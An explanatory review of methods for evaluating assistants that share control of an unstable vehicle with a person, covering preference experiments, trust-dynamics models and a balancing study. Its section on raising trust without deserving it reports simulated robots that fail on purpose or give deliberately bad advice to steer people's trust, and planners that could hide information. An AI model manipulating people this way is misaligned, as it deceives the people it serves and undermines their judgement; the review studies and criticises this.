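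| Omit | Left alone the targets the person was heading for | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | As Omit, but kept to the half of the arena away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | As Omit, but paused between targets for about as long as the person did | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | As Omit, but went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant agent was the least popular at both target densities, even though it produced the highest team score with 5 targets. With 15 targets, teams with the Omit agent scored slightly higher than teams with the Ignorant agent, but the difference was too small to be reliable. The Omit agent is a better compromise because it came close to the top in both popularity and team score at both densities.

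Popularity also depended on the task. The Bottom-Feeder fell from first place to fourth when there were more targets. Mayer and colleagues suggest that its habit of leaving the valuable targets to the person helped when targets were scarce but looked pointless when there were plenty. Similarly, people who prefer an assistant in the balancing task under gentle conditions may not prefer it when the vehicle is close to crashing, so a tester should ask about both.

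Comparisons with the Delay agent help show whether people like a partner that works at their own pace. The designers based its pause on a running average of the person's recent response times, to narrow the gap between the two players' scores. With 5 targets, people scored highest when playing with this agent. Yet only 23% chose it over the Omit agent, which was the same except for the pause, with 5 targets, and only 35% did with 15. At both densities, 79% chose it over the Ignorant agent. People evidently liked that the Delay agent left their targets alone, but there is no sign that they liked the pause.

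The results for individual pairs are much less certain than the averages. There are ten pairs of agents, so about 29 people compared each pair if Mayer and colleagues spread the pairs evenly. Samples this small make it hard to check whether the Bradley-Terry model fits. With 5 targets, 77% chose Omit over Delay and 62% chose Delay over Divide. Adding the two utility differences, the model predicts that about 85% would choose Omit over Divide, but only 57% did. People may have been weighing more than one quality, which a single utility cannot represent. But with about 29 people per pair and ten possible sets of three agents to check, one mismatch this large could easily be chance.

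### What predicted the choices

To find out why people preferred one agent, Mayer and colleagues replaced each utility with a weighted sum of measurements. The log-odds of choosing X then depend on how much X and Y differ on each one:

log-odds of choosing X = *β*₀ + *β*₁(X₁ − Y₁) + *β*₂(X₂ − Y₂) + …

Here X₁ might be the number of points the agent scored, and *β*₁ measures how much a difference in points affects the choice. The constant *β*₀ measures any tendency to pick whichever agent came first. They fitted one version of the model to data from the game and another to the ratings.

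In the game data, people preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, though neither the person's score nor the agent's had a clear effect by itself. People minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. They also disliked "steals", in which the agent caught a target that the person had marked first. The evidence for this dislike was very strong with 5 targets and inconclusive with 15, where losing one target mattered less.

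Mayer and colleagues interpret the dislike of unequal scores as a wish to contribute to the team. But the experiment did not vary the score gap independently. An agent that leaves a person's targets alone also tends to leave them with more points, so people may partly be responding to considerate behaviour rather than to the gap. A low share of participants also preferred the Delay agent to the Omit agent, so slowing an assistant down to level the scores may not make it more popular.

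In an unstable vehicle there are no separate scores, and nobody can steal a target. The nearest equivalent to a steal is probably the assistant cancelling a correction the person has already begun. A tester could count these cancellations and include them in the same kind of model.

The ratings predicted choices much better than the game data did. Mayer and colleagues fitted each model to 90% of the choices and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this until they had tested on every choice. Models using the ratings predicted 84% of choices correctly with 5 targets and 81% with 15, compared with 62% at both densities for models using the game data.

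The study's procedure almost guarantees part of that advantage. People rated the two agents side by side and chose between them on the next screen, so someone who had already decided could rate their favourite higher. Ratings also can't help a designer predict whether people will like an assistant before anyone has used it.

The 62% is also weak compared with a simpler method. Always guessing that a person preferred the more popular agent in the pair they met would have been right about 70% of the time at either density. That figure is slightly inflated, because the same choices are used to make the guess and to test it. Even so, it suggests that scores, steals and crossed paths leave out much of what people noticed about the agents.

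The ratings that predicted which bot people chose varied with the number of targets. With 5 targets, the strongest predictors were "The bot and I were a team" and "The bot had a similar playing style to me". With 15, the strongest predictor was whether the bot was fun to play with, followed by whether it was easy to play with. Only the ratings for playing style and "The bot understood my intentions" predicted choices with both 5 and 15 targets. The rating for competence did not predict choices in either case.

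The playing-style item measures how similar people felt the agent was to them, not how closely its actions matched theirs, so it does not show that copying a person's actions would make an assistant more popular. None of the eight statements was about trust. Preferring an agent because it is fun is a real preference, but it would be a mistake to report it as trust.

### When the choice has consequences

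Three years earlier, McKee and colleagues had tested whether people's impressions of an agent predict a choice with real consequences. In their game, Coins, two players walk around a small room collecting coins, each of which matches one player's colour. Under the original rules, a player gets one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Players are therefore tempted to be selfish. This is an important difference from joint control, where the assistant normally has no interests that conflict with the person's.

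Two of the four agents were selfish, and two gave equal weight to the other player's points and their own. In each pair, one agent acted normally and the other made random moves half the time. People rated the generous agents much warmer than the selfish ones, and the agents that acted normally more competent than those that made random moves.

In the first two studies, with 101 and 99 people, participants met the agents two at a time and stated how much they preferred one to the other. The second study added two points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points. The third used the same rules with 301 people, but each met only one agent. After one round, they chose whether to play the next with that agent or alone, and then played it that way.

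Warmth predicted the choice in all three studies. In the third, each extra point of rated warmth multiplied the odds of playing with the agent again by 2.1, which would raise a 50% chance to 68%. The person's score also mattered, but less. Statistical models that used the impressions of warmth and competence fitted the choices better than models that used only the score or only which agent the person had met.

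After accounting for warmth, people in the first two studies preferred the agent they thought was less competent. The effect disappeared in the third study, when people made a real choice. A skilled opponent in Coins can take more of the other player's coins, which would explain why competence didn't make an agent more appealing. There is little reason to expect the same result when both parties are trying to keep a vehicle upright.

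McKee and colleagues found that warmth predicted both stated and revealed preferences, and they conclude that the two correspond closely. But the studies used different people and offered different alternatives, so they don't show whether a person's stated preference matches what they would choose. A direct test would ask people which assistant they prefer and, in a separate session, let them pick one for a block of trials that affects their pay.

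The option to play alone is especially useful for testing an assistant, because a forced choice between two assistants always produces a winner, even if people would rather have neither. The Bradley-Terry model can include playing alone as another option with its own utility. If 60% of people choose assistant A over playing alone and 40% choose assistant B over playing alone, A's utility is about 0.4 higher than that of playing alone and B's is about 0.4 lower. The model then predicts that 69% would choose A over B. The 40% figure also shows that most people would rather play alone than with B, which a direct comparison of A and B would not reveal.

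### Order and carry-over

Participants nearly always try assistants one after the other, and the order can change the result. They get better with practice, which favours the second assistant, but they also get tired, which favours the first. The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*, in which half the participants start with one assistant and half with the other.

Suppose people prefer assistant B to assistant A by 0.4 on the utility scale, so that 60% would choose B if order had no effect. Suppose also that practice adds 0.8 to the utility of whichever assistant people use second. If everyone uses B second, the difference is 1.2 and 77% choose B. If everyone uses B first, the difference is −0.4 and 40% choose B. If half the people use each order, the two differences average 0.4, the true value. Mannan and colleagues did not counterbalance the order, so nobody can remove its effect from the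 70% to 15% preference for their retrained assistant.

Mayer and colleagues counterbalanced the order of the agents and also estimated its effect. With 5 targets, they found little sign that order mattered. With 15, in the model based on ratings, the agent that came first had an advantage of 1.07. By their equation, someone who rated two agents equally had a 75% chance of choosing the first. In the model based on game data, the advantage was only 0.23, or a 56% chance, and could have been zero. It is hard to know why the two models differ, but order effects can appear in one half of an experiment and not in the other, which is a good reason to counterbalance every time.

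Another useful check is how well presentation order alone predicts choices. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) compares its choice model with one that uses only presentation order. Its respondents are language models, but the same check works for people. If order alone predicts choices almost as well as the full model, the experiment has revealed little about the assistants.

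A tester comparing more than two assistants can't always use every order, since four assistants can be ordered in 24 ways. Four well-chosen orders are often enough. For assistants A, B, C and D, in the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, each assistant appears once in each position and once immediately after each of the others. Some designs are only partly balanced. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a Hanabi experiment in which people played with another person and with two AI agents, in four possible orders. Each AI agent came before the other in half of the orders, but the human partner was always first or last.

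*Carry-over*, in which experience with one assistant changes how a person works with the next, is a harder problem. A pilot who has learned from A to wait for an arrow may find B frustrating if B leaves more of the steering to them, while a pilot who starts with B may have no such trouble with A. Because the effect is stronger in one direction, averaging the two orders does not remove it. Unaided trials between the assistants may help the habit fade, and the tester should report the results for each order separately.

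Each person in McKee and colleagues' third study met only one agent, which prevented carry-over between agents. But this design requires many participants. If 70% of people would continue with assistant A and 50% with assistant B, detecting the difference takes about 93 people per assistant, or 186 in all.

### How many people to test

Comparing two assistants within the same people takes fewer participants. Suppose the true preference for X is a share *p* of the population, and the tester wants an 80% chance of distinguishing it from an even split, using the conventional 5% threshold for significance. The number of people needed is roughly

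*n* = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5) ]²

The formula gives a sample size of about 20 people to detect a true preference of 80%, 47 for 70%, and 194 for 60%. It is an approximation, and an exact test needs a few more people. The formula counts only people who express a preference, so if 15% are likely to be undecided, the tester should recruit 56 people instead of 47.

Small studies can easily miss a real preference. With 20 people, at least 15 have to choose the same assistant for the result to be significant. If 70% of people actually prefer one assistant, a study of that size will get a significant result only about 42% of the time. With 29 people, roughly the number for each pair in Mayer and colleagues' experiment, the chance is still only about half. Their averages for each agent are more precise because each combines about 115 choices, which gives a standard error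 of around 4 or 5 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish the Bottom-Feeder's 67% from the Ignorant agent's 20%, but not from the Omit agent's 65%.

Collecting more choices from each person doesn't make up for testing too few people. If twenty people choose six times each, the tester has 120 choices, but if each person keeps choosing the same assistant, the tester learns little more than from the first 20. The analysis has to account for repeated choices by the same person, for instance by including a term for each person's own preference in the statistical model. Repeated choices also show how consistent each person is.

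It also matters how many copies of each assistant people try. Reinforcement learning involves chance, so training the same kind of assistant twice can produce two that behave differently. If everyone tries the same copy, the tester can't tell whether people like the training method or just that copy. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) plan to deal with this by training ten copies of each of four types of AI agent. Each participant will fire a simulated lander's side thrusters while an agent fires its main engine. Each copy will play with ten of the 100 participants, who will rank the four types at the end.

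## Predicting how trust rises and falls with experience

A person's opinion of an assistant at the end of a session usually depends on more than the last trial. A designer who can predict how trust changes during a session can tell when someone is about to give up on a good assistant or has begun to rely on a bad one. Most models of these changes treat trust as a number that goes up when the machine does well and down when it fails.

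### Trust as a time series

An early and influential model came from experiments in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators could use any of three automatic controllers or do the same job by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four of these experiments, and Lee and Neville Moray published results from them in 1992 and 1994. The operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control while the experimenters introduced faults.

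Faults lowered trust, but the effect of even a brief fault spread over several trials. A simplified version of the model shows how this works:

*T*ₜ = *φT*ₜ₋₁ + *aP*ₜ − *bF*ₜ + *c*

Here *T*ₜ is trust after trial *t*, *P*ₜ is how well the plant performed, and *F*ₜ is 1 if there was a fault and 0 if not. The number *φ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. If *φ* is 0.8 and a fault lowers trust by 1 point, trust is still 0.8 points lower than it would have been one trial later, and 0.33 points lower five trials later. If the fault recurs in every trial, the total loss approaches 5 points, because 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

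Trust can hold up better than this equation predicts when a fault is permanent. According to Lee and See, trust declines only until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. They also report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant error. An assistant whose arrows always come slightly late may therefore keep more trust than one that is usually on time but sometimes wrong for no visible reason.

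Not every result from these plant studies has held up. Muir and Moray, who used a similar simulation, concluded that trust rests first on faith, then dependability and finally predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

### When people take back control

Lee and Moray's rule that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves also predicts when they will switch back to manual control. If an operator rates their trust in the automation at 7 and their self-confidence at 5, a fault that lowers trust to 4 should make them switch to manual. An operator with the same trust but a self-confidence of 3 should leave the automation on after that fault.

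Lee's model combined the changes in trust and self-confidence with a bias for each operator. It explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers, and it also worked in another experiment with different faults. Because the model includes each operator's bias, these percentages do not measure how well it would predict a new operator's choices.

Later studies in Lee and See's review also suggest that self-confidence affects trust and reliance. Errors by a car navigation aid reduced both more when drivers knew the city well. In another study, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. An assistant trained by imitation could likewise get less use than its performance justifies.

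Comparing trust with self-confidence predicts switches to manual control better than switches to automatic control. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, and the others kept manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. A disoriented pilot who has taken back control might hold on to it in the same way, so a model that assumes people return to the assistant as readily as they left it will be too optimistic.

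Trust may also fail to recover because people stop seeing what the machine can do. Lee and See point out that an operator who runs a pump by hand gets no evidence of how well the automatic controller would have run it. People can still watch a system that only provides information, so a pilot who ignores its arrows keeps getting evidence of how good they are, while a pilot who has switched off an override gets no further evidence about it.

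### When in a session the robot fails

The studies closest to joint control in this line of research used a real robot on a slalom course. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) let people switch between full autonomy and sharing the driving with the robot, while also doing a second task. The autonomous mode became unreliable at preset places early, in the middle or late in the run.

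The timing of the drop affected how often people switched modes. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues analyzed the data further in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* and counted 125 switches when the drop came early, 181 when it came in the middle and 94 when it came late. An audio message announced each wrong turn, but no more than 12% of the switches in any condition followed one of these messages, so people were evidently reacting to much more than announced errors.

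In a follow-up experiment, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) measured trust both during and after the run. They found that ratings at the end of a run did not reflect the trust people had lost when reliability dropped early. Trust also showed inertia, meaning it lagged behind changes in the robot.

Lee and See cite evidence that people trust and use a system less if it starts out unreliable, even after it improves. The difference may be that people have time to see the robot recover from a short dip in reliability, whereas a poor start shapes their expectations and discourages them from using it at all.

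The slalom studies also raise a problem for any model based on the machine's successes and failures. In the 2012 experiment, people's trust depended more strongly on their own actions than on the robot's performance. Among people who had switched modes after a warning, Kaniarasu and colleagues found that those who had received more warnings reported less trust (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more time in full autonomy (0.42). They suggest that people could not tell the robot's failures from their own and settled for the easier mode. If so, a model given the exact times of the robot's failures may still predict trust badly.

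### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a model that is simple enough to work out by hand. It keeps two running totals, *α* for good experiences and *β* for bad ones, and predicts that

trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*).

Each success adds a fixed amount, *w*ˢ, to *α*, and each failure adds another fixed amount, *w*ᶠ, to *β*. The two totals define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each trust level is, from 0 to 1. The formula gives the average of that curve, and the curve narrows as the totals grow.

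Suppose a person starts with totals of 6 and 4, a success adds 1, and a failure adds 3:

| After | *α* | *β* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Three successes | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| One failure | 9 | 7 | 0.56 |
| Three more successes | 12 | 7 | 0.63 |

The assistant has succeeded six times out of seven, but trust is only 0.03 higher than at the start. Guo and Yang found that most people in their data gave failures more weight than successes. Even with equal weights, a failure changes trust more than a success whenever trust is above 0.5, because trust then has more room to fall than to rise.

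Trust becomes steadier as experience accumulates. At the start, a single failure would reduce it from 0.60 to 0.46. After 45 successes and 5 failures, the totals are 51 and 19, and one more failure reduces trust only from 0.73 to 0.70. If the assistant succeeds with a constant probability *r*, trust eventually settles at

*rw*ˢ / (*rw*ˢ + (1 − *r*)*w*ᶠ).

With the weights above, trust settles at 0.75 for an assistant that is right 90% of the time and at 0.57 for one that is right 80% of the time. Trust ratings and accuracy are on different scales. A rating of 0.57 is not an estimate that the assistant will be right 57% of the time, so it does not prove that people undertrust the second assistant.

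The model's final prediction depends on how many failures happened but not when. If the failure in the table had come first, trust would have dropped to 0.46 and then climbed to the same 0.63. This fits the finding that end-of-run ratings hide early losses, but the model can't explain why a poor start sometimes has a lasting effect.

Guo and Yang also assume that the machine's ability stays constant. If a software update made an assistant much worse, someone in the model with totals of 51 and 19 would lose trust very slowly. A developer could make old experience fade by shrinking both totals slightly before adding each new result, but early failures would then count for less than late ones, which would make the lasting effect of a poor start even harder to explain.

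### Fitting the model to one person

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. The participants steered the drones with a joystick and checked their images for threats, with help from an imperfect automatic detector. The automation they rated only detected threats, so the data come from working with a decision aid rather than from joint control.

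The model has four unknowns for each person: the two starting totals and the two weights. Guo and Yang estimated typical values from the other 38 participants, then adjusted them to fit the person's own ratings from the first 10 trials and every tenth trial after that. Between ratings, the model's only new input was the detector's successes and failures.

The typical error (the root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model. Asking for ratings more often reduced the error more than extending the initial period of ratings did. The error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25th. Extending the initial period from 5 to 40 trials reduced it from 0.076 to 0.068.

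Guo and Yang compared the model with two earlier ones, but not with the simple rule of predicting that a person's next rating will match their latest one. That rule might do well because trust barely changes once it has settled, so anyone who adopts the model should check that it predicts trust better than the rule does.

The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang divided their participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" gave ratings that swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also reports three types and presents a model for predicting a person's type from their characteristics. Averages can hide these differences. If one person's trust stays at 0.9 and another's stays at 0.1, their average is 0.5, which is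 far from both.

### Repairing trust after a failure

In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015), robots guided people through a navigation task, and people's trust fell significantly after a single failure.

The Beta model gives a rough estimate of how long recovery takes. The number of successes needed to bring trust back to its earlier level is

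(*w*ᶠ / *w*ˢ) × (*α* / *β*),

where *α* and *β* are the totals just before the failure. In the example, this is 3 × 9/4, or 6.75, so the assistant needs seven successes in a row to return to 0.69. If trust had been 0.9, it would need 27. For someone with long experience, the loss itself would be small, but it would still take 27 successes to make up.

Explaining a failure can help repair trust, as can further successes. Lee and See report that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, so it helps to tell them what went wrong and when it is likely to happen again. They also report that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. With split controls, identifying which function failed may therefore protect trust in the others.

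According to the summary of the slalom research project on Grantome, a database of research grants, status feedback could improve trust in the robot but increased the operator's workload. In an unstable vehicle, it would therefore be better to explain a failure between trials than during a fall. If the person has switched the assistant off, the developer could also replay the last trial and show what the assistant would have done. This would provide evidence of its ability without requiring the person to depend on it.

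Li and Zhang make the robot responsible for repairing trust. Their rescue robots estimate a person's trust and adjust how often they follow instructions that conflict with the robots' own plans.

### Inferring trust from what people do

The Beta model learns about a person only from ratings. OPTIMo, which Xu and Dudek published in 2015, also uses behaviour. As Guo and Yang describe it, OPTIMo treats trust as a hidden quantity and estimates it from the machine's performance and the person's actions, such as interventions. It does this with a dynamic Bayesian network, a chain of probability estimates in which each one is the starting point for the next. The model raises or lowers its estimate based on the machine's performance, then corrects it using the person's behaviour.

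A simplified example with two levels of trust illustrates the correction. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to high and low trust, and that people with high trust take over in 10% of difficult moments and people with low trust in 40%. If the person takes over, the probability of high trust falls from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. If they don't, it rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. A takeover changes the estimate much more because it is rarer.

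In Guo and Yang's comparison, OPTIMo had an error of 0.139, nearly twice that of the Beta model. But they had removed the behavioural data to give all the models the same information, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the full version of OPTIMo works.

When a person and an assistant control a task jointly, the software could use the person's pushes against the assistant instead of takeovers. Like a follow rate, these pushes would need a baseline.

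### A robot that plans around trust

A robot that can estimate trust can also plan how to change it. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a task where a person and a robot arm cleared three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. On each turn, the robot reached for an object, and the person decided whether to let it continue or to pick up the object themselves.

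The team earned 1 point if the robot moved a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It lost nothing if the robot dropped a bottle, 4 points if it dropped the can and 9 if it dropped the glass. If the person stepped in, the score did not change.

To learn how people behave, Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each object. In the resulting model, trust raises the person's belief, *b*, that the robot will succeed with an object. The probability that they let it continue is then

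1 / (1 + e^−(*b* × points for success + (1 − *b*) × points for failure)).

Suppose *b* rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The probability that the person lets the robot continue then rises from 35% to 86% for the wine glass, but only from 67% to 71% for a bottle. Trust therefore matters most for the glass, and the robot should build trust before reaching for it.

The planner is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard method for choosing a sequence of actions when something important, in this case trust, is hidden. It generated the order itself, with the bottles first and the glass last. The comparison robot did not account for trust and began with the most valuable object, the glass.

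Chen and colleagues compared the two robots online with 201 people, and in person with 20. Each participant worked with only one version, and the robot never dropped anything. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass when the robot accounted for trust. In person, nobody stepped in for the can, and interventions for the glass fell by 71%. Team scores were significantly higher in both experiments.

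However, average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. The planner's advantage came from reaching for the glass after trust had grown. A robot that always moved the bottles first might have done just as well without estimating trust, but the experiments did not include one.

### Raising trust without deserving it

A system that plans around trust may learn to raise it without getting better at the task. Trust in Chen and colleagues' robot was justified, because it could move every object. But a robot that always drops wine glasses could build the same trust by starting with the bottles. Similarly, an assistant could gain a pilot's trust with easy corrections at a tilt of 10° and then give bad advice at 50°.

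According to the project summary on Grantome, operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation. A planner rewarded for high trust could therefore learn to raise it in a worse way, by showing people less information.

One reply is that a planner should maximise the team's results and treat trust only as a means. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that had a 90% chance of dropping the glass and could also fail on purpose. It reached for the can first. If the simulated person let it continue, the robot inferred high trust and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would step in before it reached the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this strategy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust.

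The simulation shows that more trust can make a team perform worse. But the robot still manipulated the person, by failing on purpose so that the person would trust it less. Chen and colleagues chose this approach partly because their robot arm could not speak. They had also cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3, so the robot lost little by failing. In an unstable vehicle, a deliberately bad correction could cause a crash. An assistant with a display could instead warn the pilot that it is unreliable at steep tilts.

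A planner that maximises results also needs an accurate model of the person. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that inspects 15 sites and recommends whether a person should wear protective gear at each one. The robot deliberately gave distrustful people bad recommendations when it assumed they would do the opposite of what it recommended, but not when it assumed they would use their own judgement.

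To discourage this manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for correct recommendations, which was largest at the first sites. The bonus only partly fixed the problem when trust started low. In one test, simulated people with a starting trust of 0.33 used their own judgement, but the robot planned as if they would do the opposite of what it recommended. Without the bonus, the mission scored −809 on average and trust ended at 0.22, compared with −763 and 0.35 with the bonus. A robot that planned for people's actual behaviour did better still without a bonus, scoring −711 with a final trust of 0.48.

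Another reply is to make calibrated trust the goal. *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback* models trust and workload for this purpose in people who use a decision aid. A developer could reward the planner when the person follows correct suggestions and rejects wrong ones, and let it influence trust only by giving true information. This is probably the best answer to the objection, but the assistant must know when it is likely to be wrong. If it is confidently wrong at 50°, it will calibrate the pilot's trust to its own mistaken estimate.

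### Using these models when both parties steer

None of these studies fitted its model to data from a person and an assistant balancing a vehicle together. The plant operators supervised automatic controllers, the drone pilots used a threat detector, and the table-clearing participants approved or stopped one action at a time. In all three settings, it was fairly clear what the machine had done.

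Continuous steering makes it hard to decide what counts as one experience. Suppose an assistant displays two arrows a second and the developer counts each one as a success or failure. After a single 30-second trial, success and failure totals that started at 6 and 4 would grow by at least 60 combined, and the model would predict that trust hardly changes from then on. If the developer instead counts each trial as one experience, ten trials provide only ten updates from which to estimate four unknowns.

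Counting trials makes more sense, because people can rate their trust in the pauses between trials and will know whether the vehicle crashed. The developer can take the starting values from earlier participants, as Guo and Yang did. Ratings can also be collected with a slider. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people could move one whenever they liked while they commanded a remote robot arm on a simulated space station, but someone balancing a vehicle has little attention to spare for it.

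After each crash, the developer should also ask the person whether they blame the assistant or themselves. If trust falls only after crashes that people blame on the assistant, the model should use their judgement of who failed, even when the log shows they were wrong.

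## The balancing experiment, before and after retraining

Mannan and colleagues expected people to accept help more readily from an assistant that balances the way people do, even if it balances less well. They trained 26 candidate assistants, screened them on simulated pilots and tested the best five with 20 people, then retrained those five and tested them again. The study is small, but the paper gives enough detail to check how well the results support its conclusions.

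### A vehicle whose tilt people cannot see

The task began with a physical machine at Brandeis University that rolled left and right like an upside-down pendulum. Blindfolded participants lay strapped into it and used a joystick to try to keep it at its balance point. Because they turned in a horizontal plane, they couldn't use gravity to sense how far they had rolled. About 90% said they felt disoriented, and recordings showed that all of them drifted away from the balance point. Recordings of 34 people, who each did 40 trials of 100 seconds, later became training data for the assistants.

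The 2024 study used a computer-screen version of the balancing task. Participants saw a disc of dots that rolled to one side or the other. From one frame to the next, half the dots moved together and the other half jumped at random. Participants could still tell roughly how fast the disc was turning, but not how far it had tilted.

The simulated vehicle obeys the same equation as the machine:

acceleration = 600 × sin(tilt), in degrees per second squared.

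The vehicle accelerates away from balance at about 155°/s² when tilted 15° and about 424°/s² when tilted 45°, so a late correction has to be much stronger than an early one. It crashes at 60°, then restarts between 7.5° and 15° from balance. If it starts at rest at 10° and nobody corrects it, it reaches 15° in about 0.3 seconds.

### The five assistants

Three of the final five were reinforcement-learning assistants. Two of them, SAC and DDPG, take their names from the standard algorithms that trained them (soft actor-critic and deep deterministic policy gradient). Beyond 30° from balance, their reward in training was

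−(*θ*² + 0.1*ω*² + 0.01*d*²),

where *θ* is the tilt, *ω* is the speed of rotation and *d* is how far the assistant pushes the joystick. Mannan and colleagues wanted this reward to encourage small adjustments like those of skilled people, but it gives an assistant little reason to push gently. With angles in radians, a tilt of 40° costs about 0.49, while pushing the joystick all the way costs only another 0.01. Within 30°, a hard push costs nothing.

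The third, SAC-AIRL, used the SAC algorithm with a reward inferred from recordings of four skilled people through adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. In this method, a second network learns to tell the assistant's actions from the people's, and the assistant gets a higher reward when its actions are harder to tell from theirs.

The other two assistants were trained to imitate people. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple neural network. It took only the present moment as input and learned from people of all skill levels. The other was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type designed for sequences. It took the last 0.2 seconds as input and learned only from skilled people.

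Mannan also had every candidate balance the vehicle alone for three 30-second trials. Of the final five, only the LSTM crashed, and it crashed eight times. Balancing well alone did not guarantee that a candidate would help a pilot. One MLP held the vehicle almost motionless but was not the most effective assistant for any of the simulated pilots.

### When an arrow appears

An arrow appears if the tilt exceeds 15°, or if it exceeds 12° and a crash predictor puts the chance of a crash above 80%. The arrow shows only a direction, so the person can't see whether the assistant would have tapped the joystick or pushed it hard. The person can notice the assistant's style only from when its arrows appear, change direction and disappear.

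The crash predictor comes from *Crash Prediction Using Deep Learning in a Disorienting Spaceflight Analog Balancing Task* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2022). It uses the last second of movement to predict whether a crash will happen within the next 800 milliseconds. When the researchers set it to catch 95% of crashes, about half of its warnings were false. Many of the crashes it missed began near the balance point, where a disoriented person suddenly pushed the wrong way.

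Its warnings also come too late for most people to act on. Wang and colleagues calculated that an immediate correction could prevent 80.7% of crashes, but one made after 400 milliseconds, a plausible human reaction time, could prevent only 30.3%. They suggest letting the computer take control briefly at such moments. An assistant that can only display arrows has to display them earlier, as it does under the 15° rule.

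The 15° rule also means that the crash predictor matters only between 12° and 15°, because beyond 15° the arrow appears whatever the predictor's output. The predictor's 80% threshold can therefore have had little effect on how many arrows people saw. Arrows were on screen for 69% to 75% of the time, so they worked more like continuous steering advice than like a warning.

### Screening on simulated pilots

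Mannan and colleagues first tried the 26 assistants on six digital twins, because 20 people could not test them all. They built a good, a medium and a bad pilot from recordings of the physical machine, and another three from recordings of the screen version. Each twin did three 30-second trials with each assistant, for a total of 468 trials, or 3.9 hours of balancing. The twin had an 80% chance of accepting each suggestion from the assistant. When it accepted one, it acted after about 0.4 seconds, with a small random error.

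Without help, the six twins crashed 123 times in total. The changes that Mannan and colleagues report for each twin add up to the following totals with help:

| Assistant | Crashes, all six twins |
|---|---|
| None | 123 |
| SAC-AIRL | 37 |
| SAC | 48 |
| DDPG | 55 |
| MLP | 91 |
| LSTM | 125 |

The LSTM qualified for the human study even though the twins crashed slightly more with it, because an assistant needed a significant improvement on only one measure. This standard was easy to meet because 26 assistants and six main measures gave 156 opportunities for an improvement to appear by chance.

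The twins were also only rough copies of people. Each twin of a screen pilot learned from just three participants, and the "medium" one crashed 40 times in 90 seconds, while the "bad" one crashed 23 times. The screening is therefore better evidence that an assistant helps a range of clumsy pilots than that it suits a particular level of skill.

Its weakest assumption is the 80% acceptance rate. Nobody had measured how often people follow advice in this task, so Mannan and colleagues took the figure from research in other areas, including self-driving cars and clinical decisions. The real participants followed the advice about 44% of the time.

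The difference could change which assistant looks best. Suppose an assistant suggests a hard push towards balance and, a moment later, a push the other way to stop the vehicle overshooting. A twin that accepts each suggestion independently 80% of the time makes both pushes 64% of the time and the first alone 16% of the time. If it accepts 44%, it makes both pushes 19% of the time and the first alone 25% of the time. An assistant that depends on the second push could therefore do well in the screening but badly with people.

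The twins also accepted every assistant's suggestions equally often, whereas real participants followed some types much more than others. A developer can check how much this matters by rerunning the simulation with acceptance rates of, say, 30%, 50% and 80%. If the ranking changes, the developer should measure the real rate with a few people before choosing which assistants to test further.

### Two sessions with 20 people

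Each participant came for two sessions about a week apart. Every task consisted of three 30-second trials.

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Balance alone | Balance alone |
| Task 2 | Balance with arrows from an assistant | Balance with arrows from a different type of assistant |
| Task 3 | Watch the same assistant steer, and show with the joystick which way they would push | Balance with arrows from a retrained version of the Task 2 assistant |

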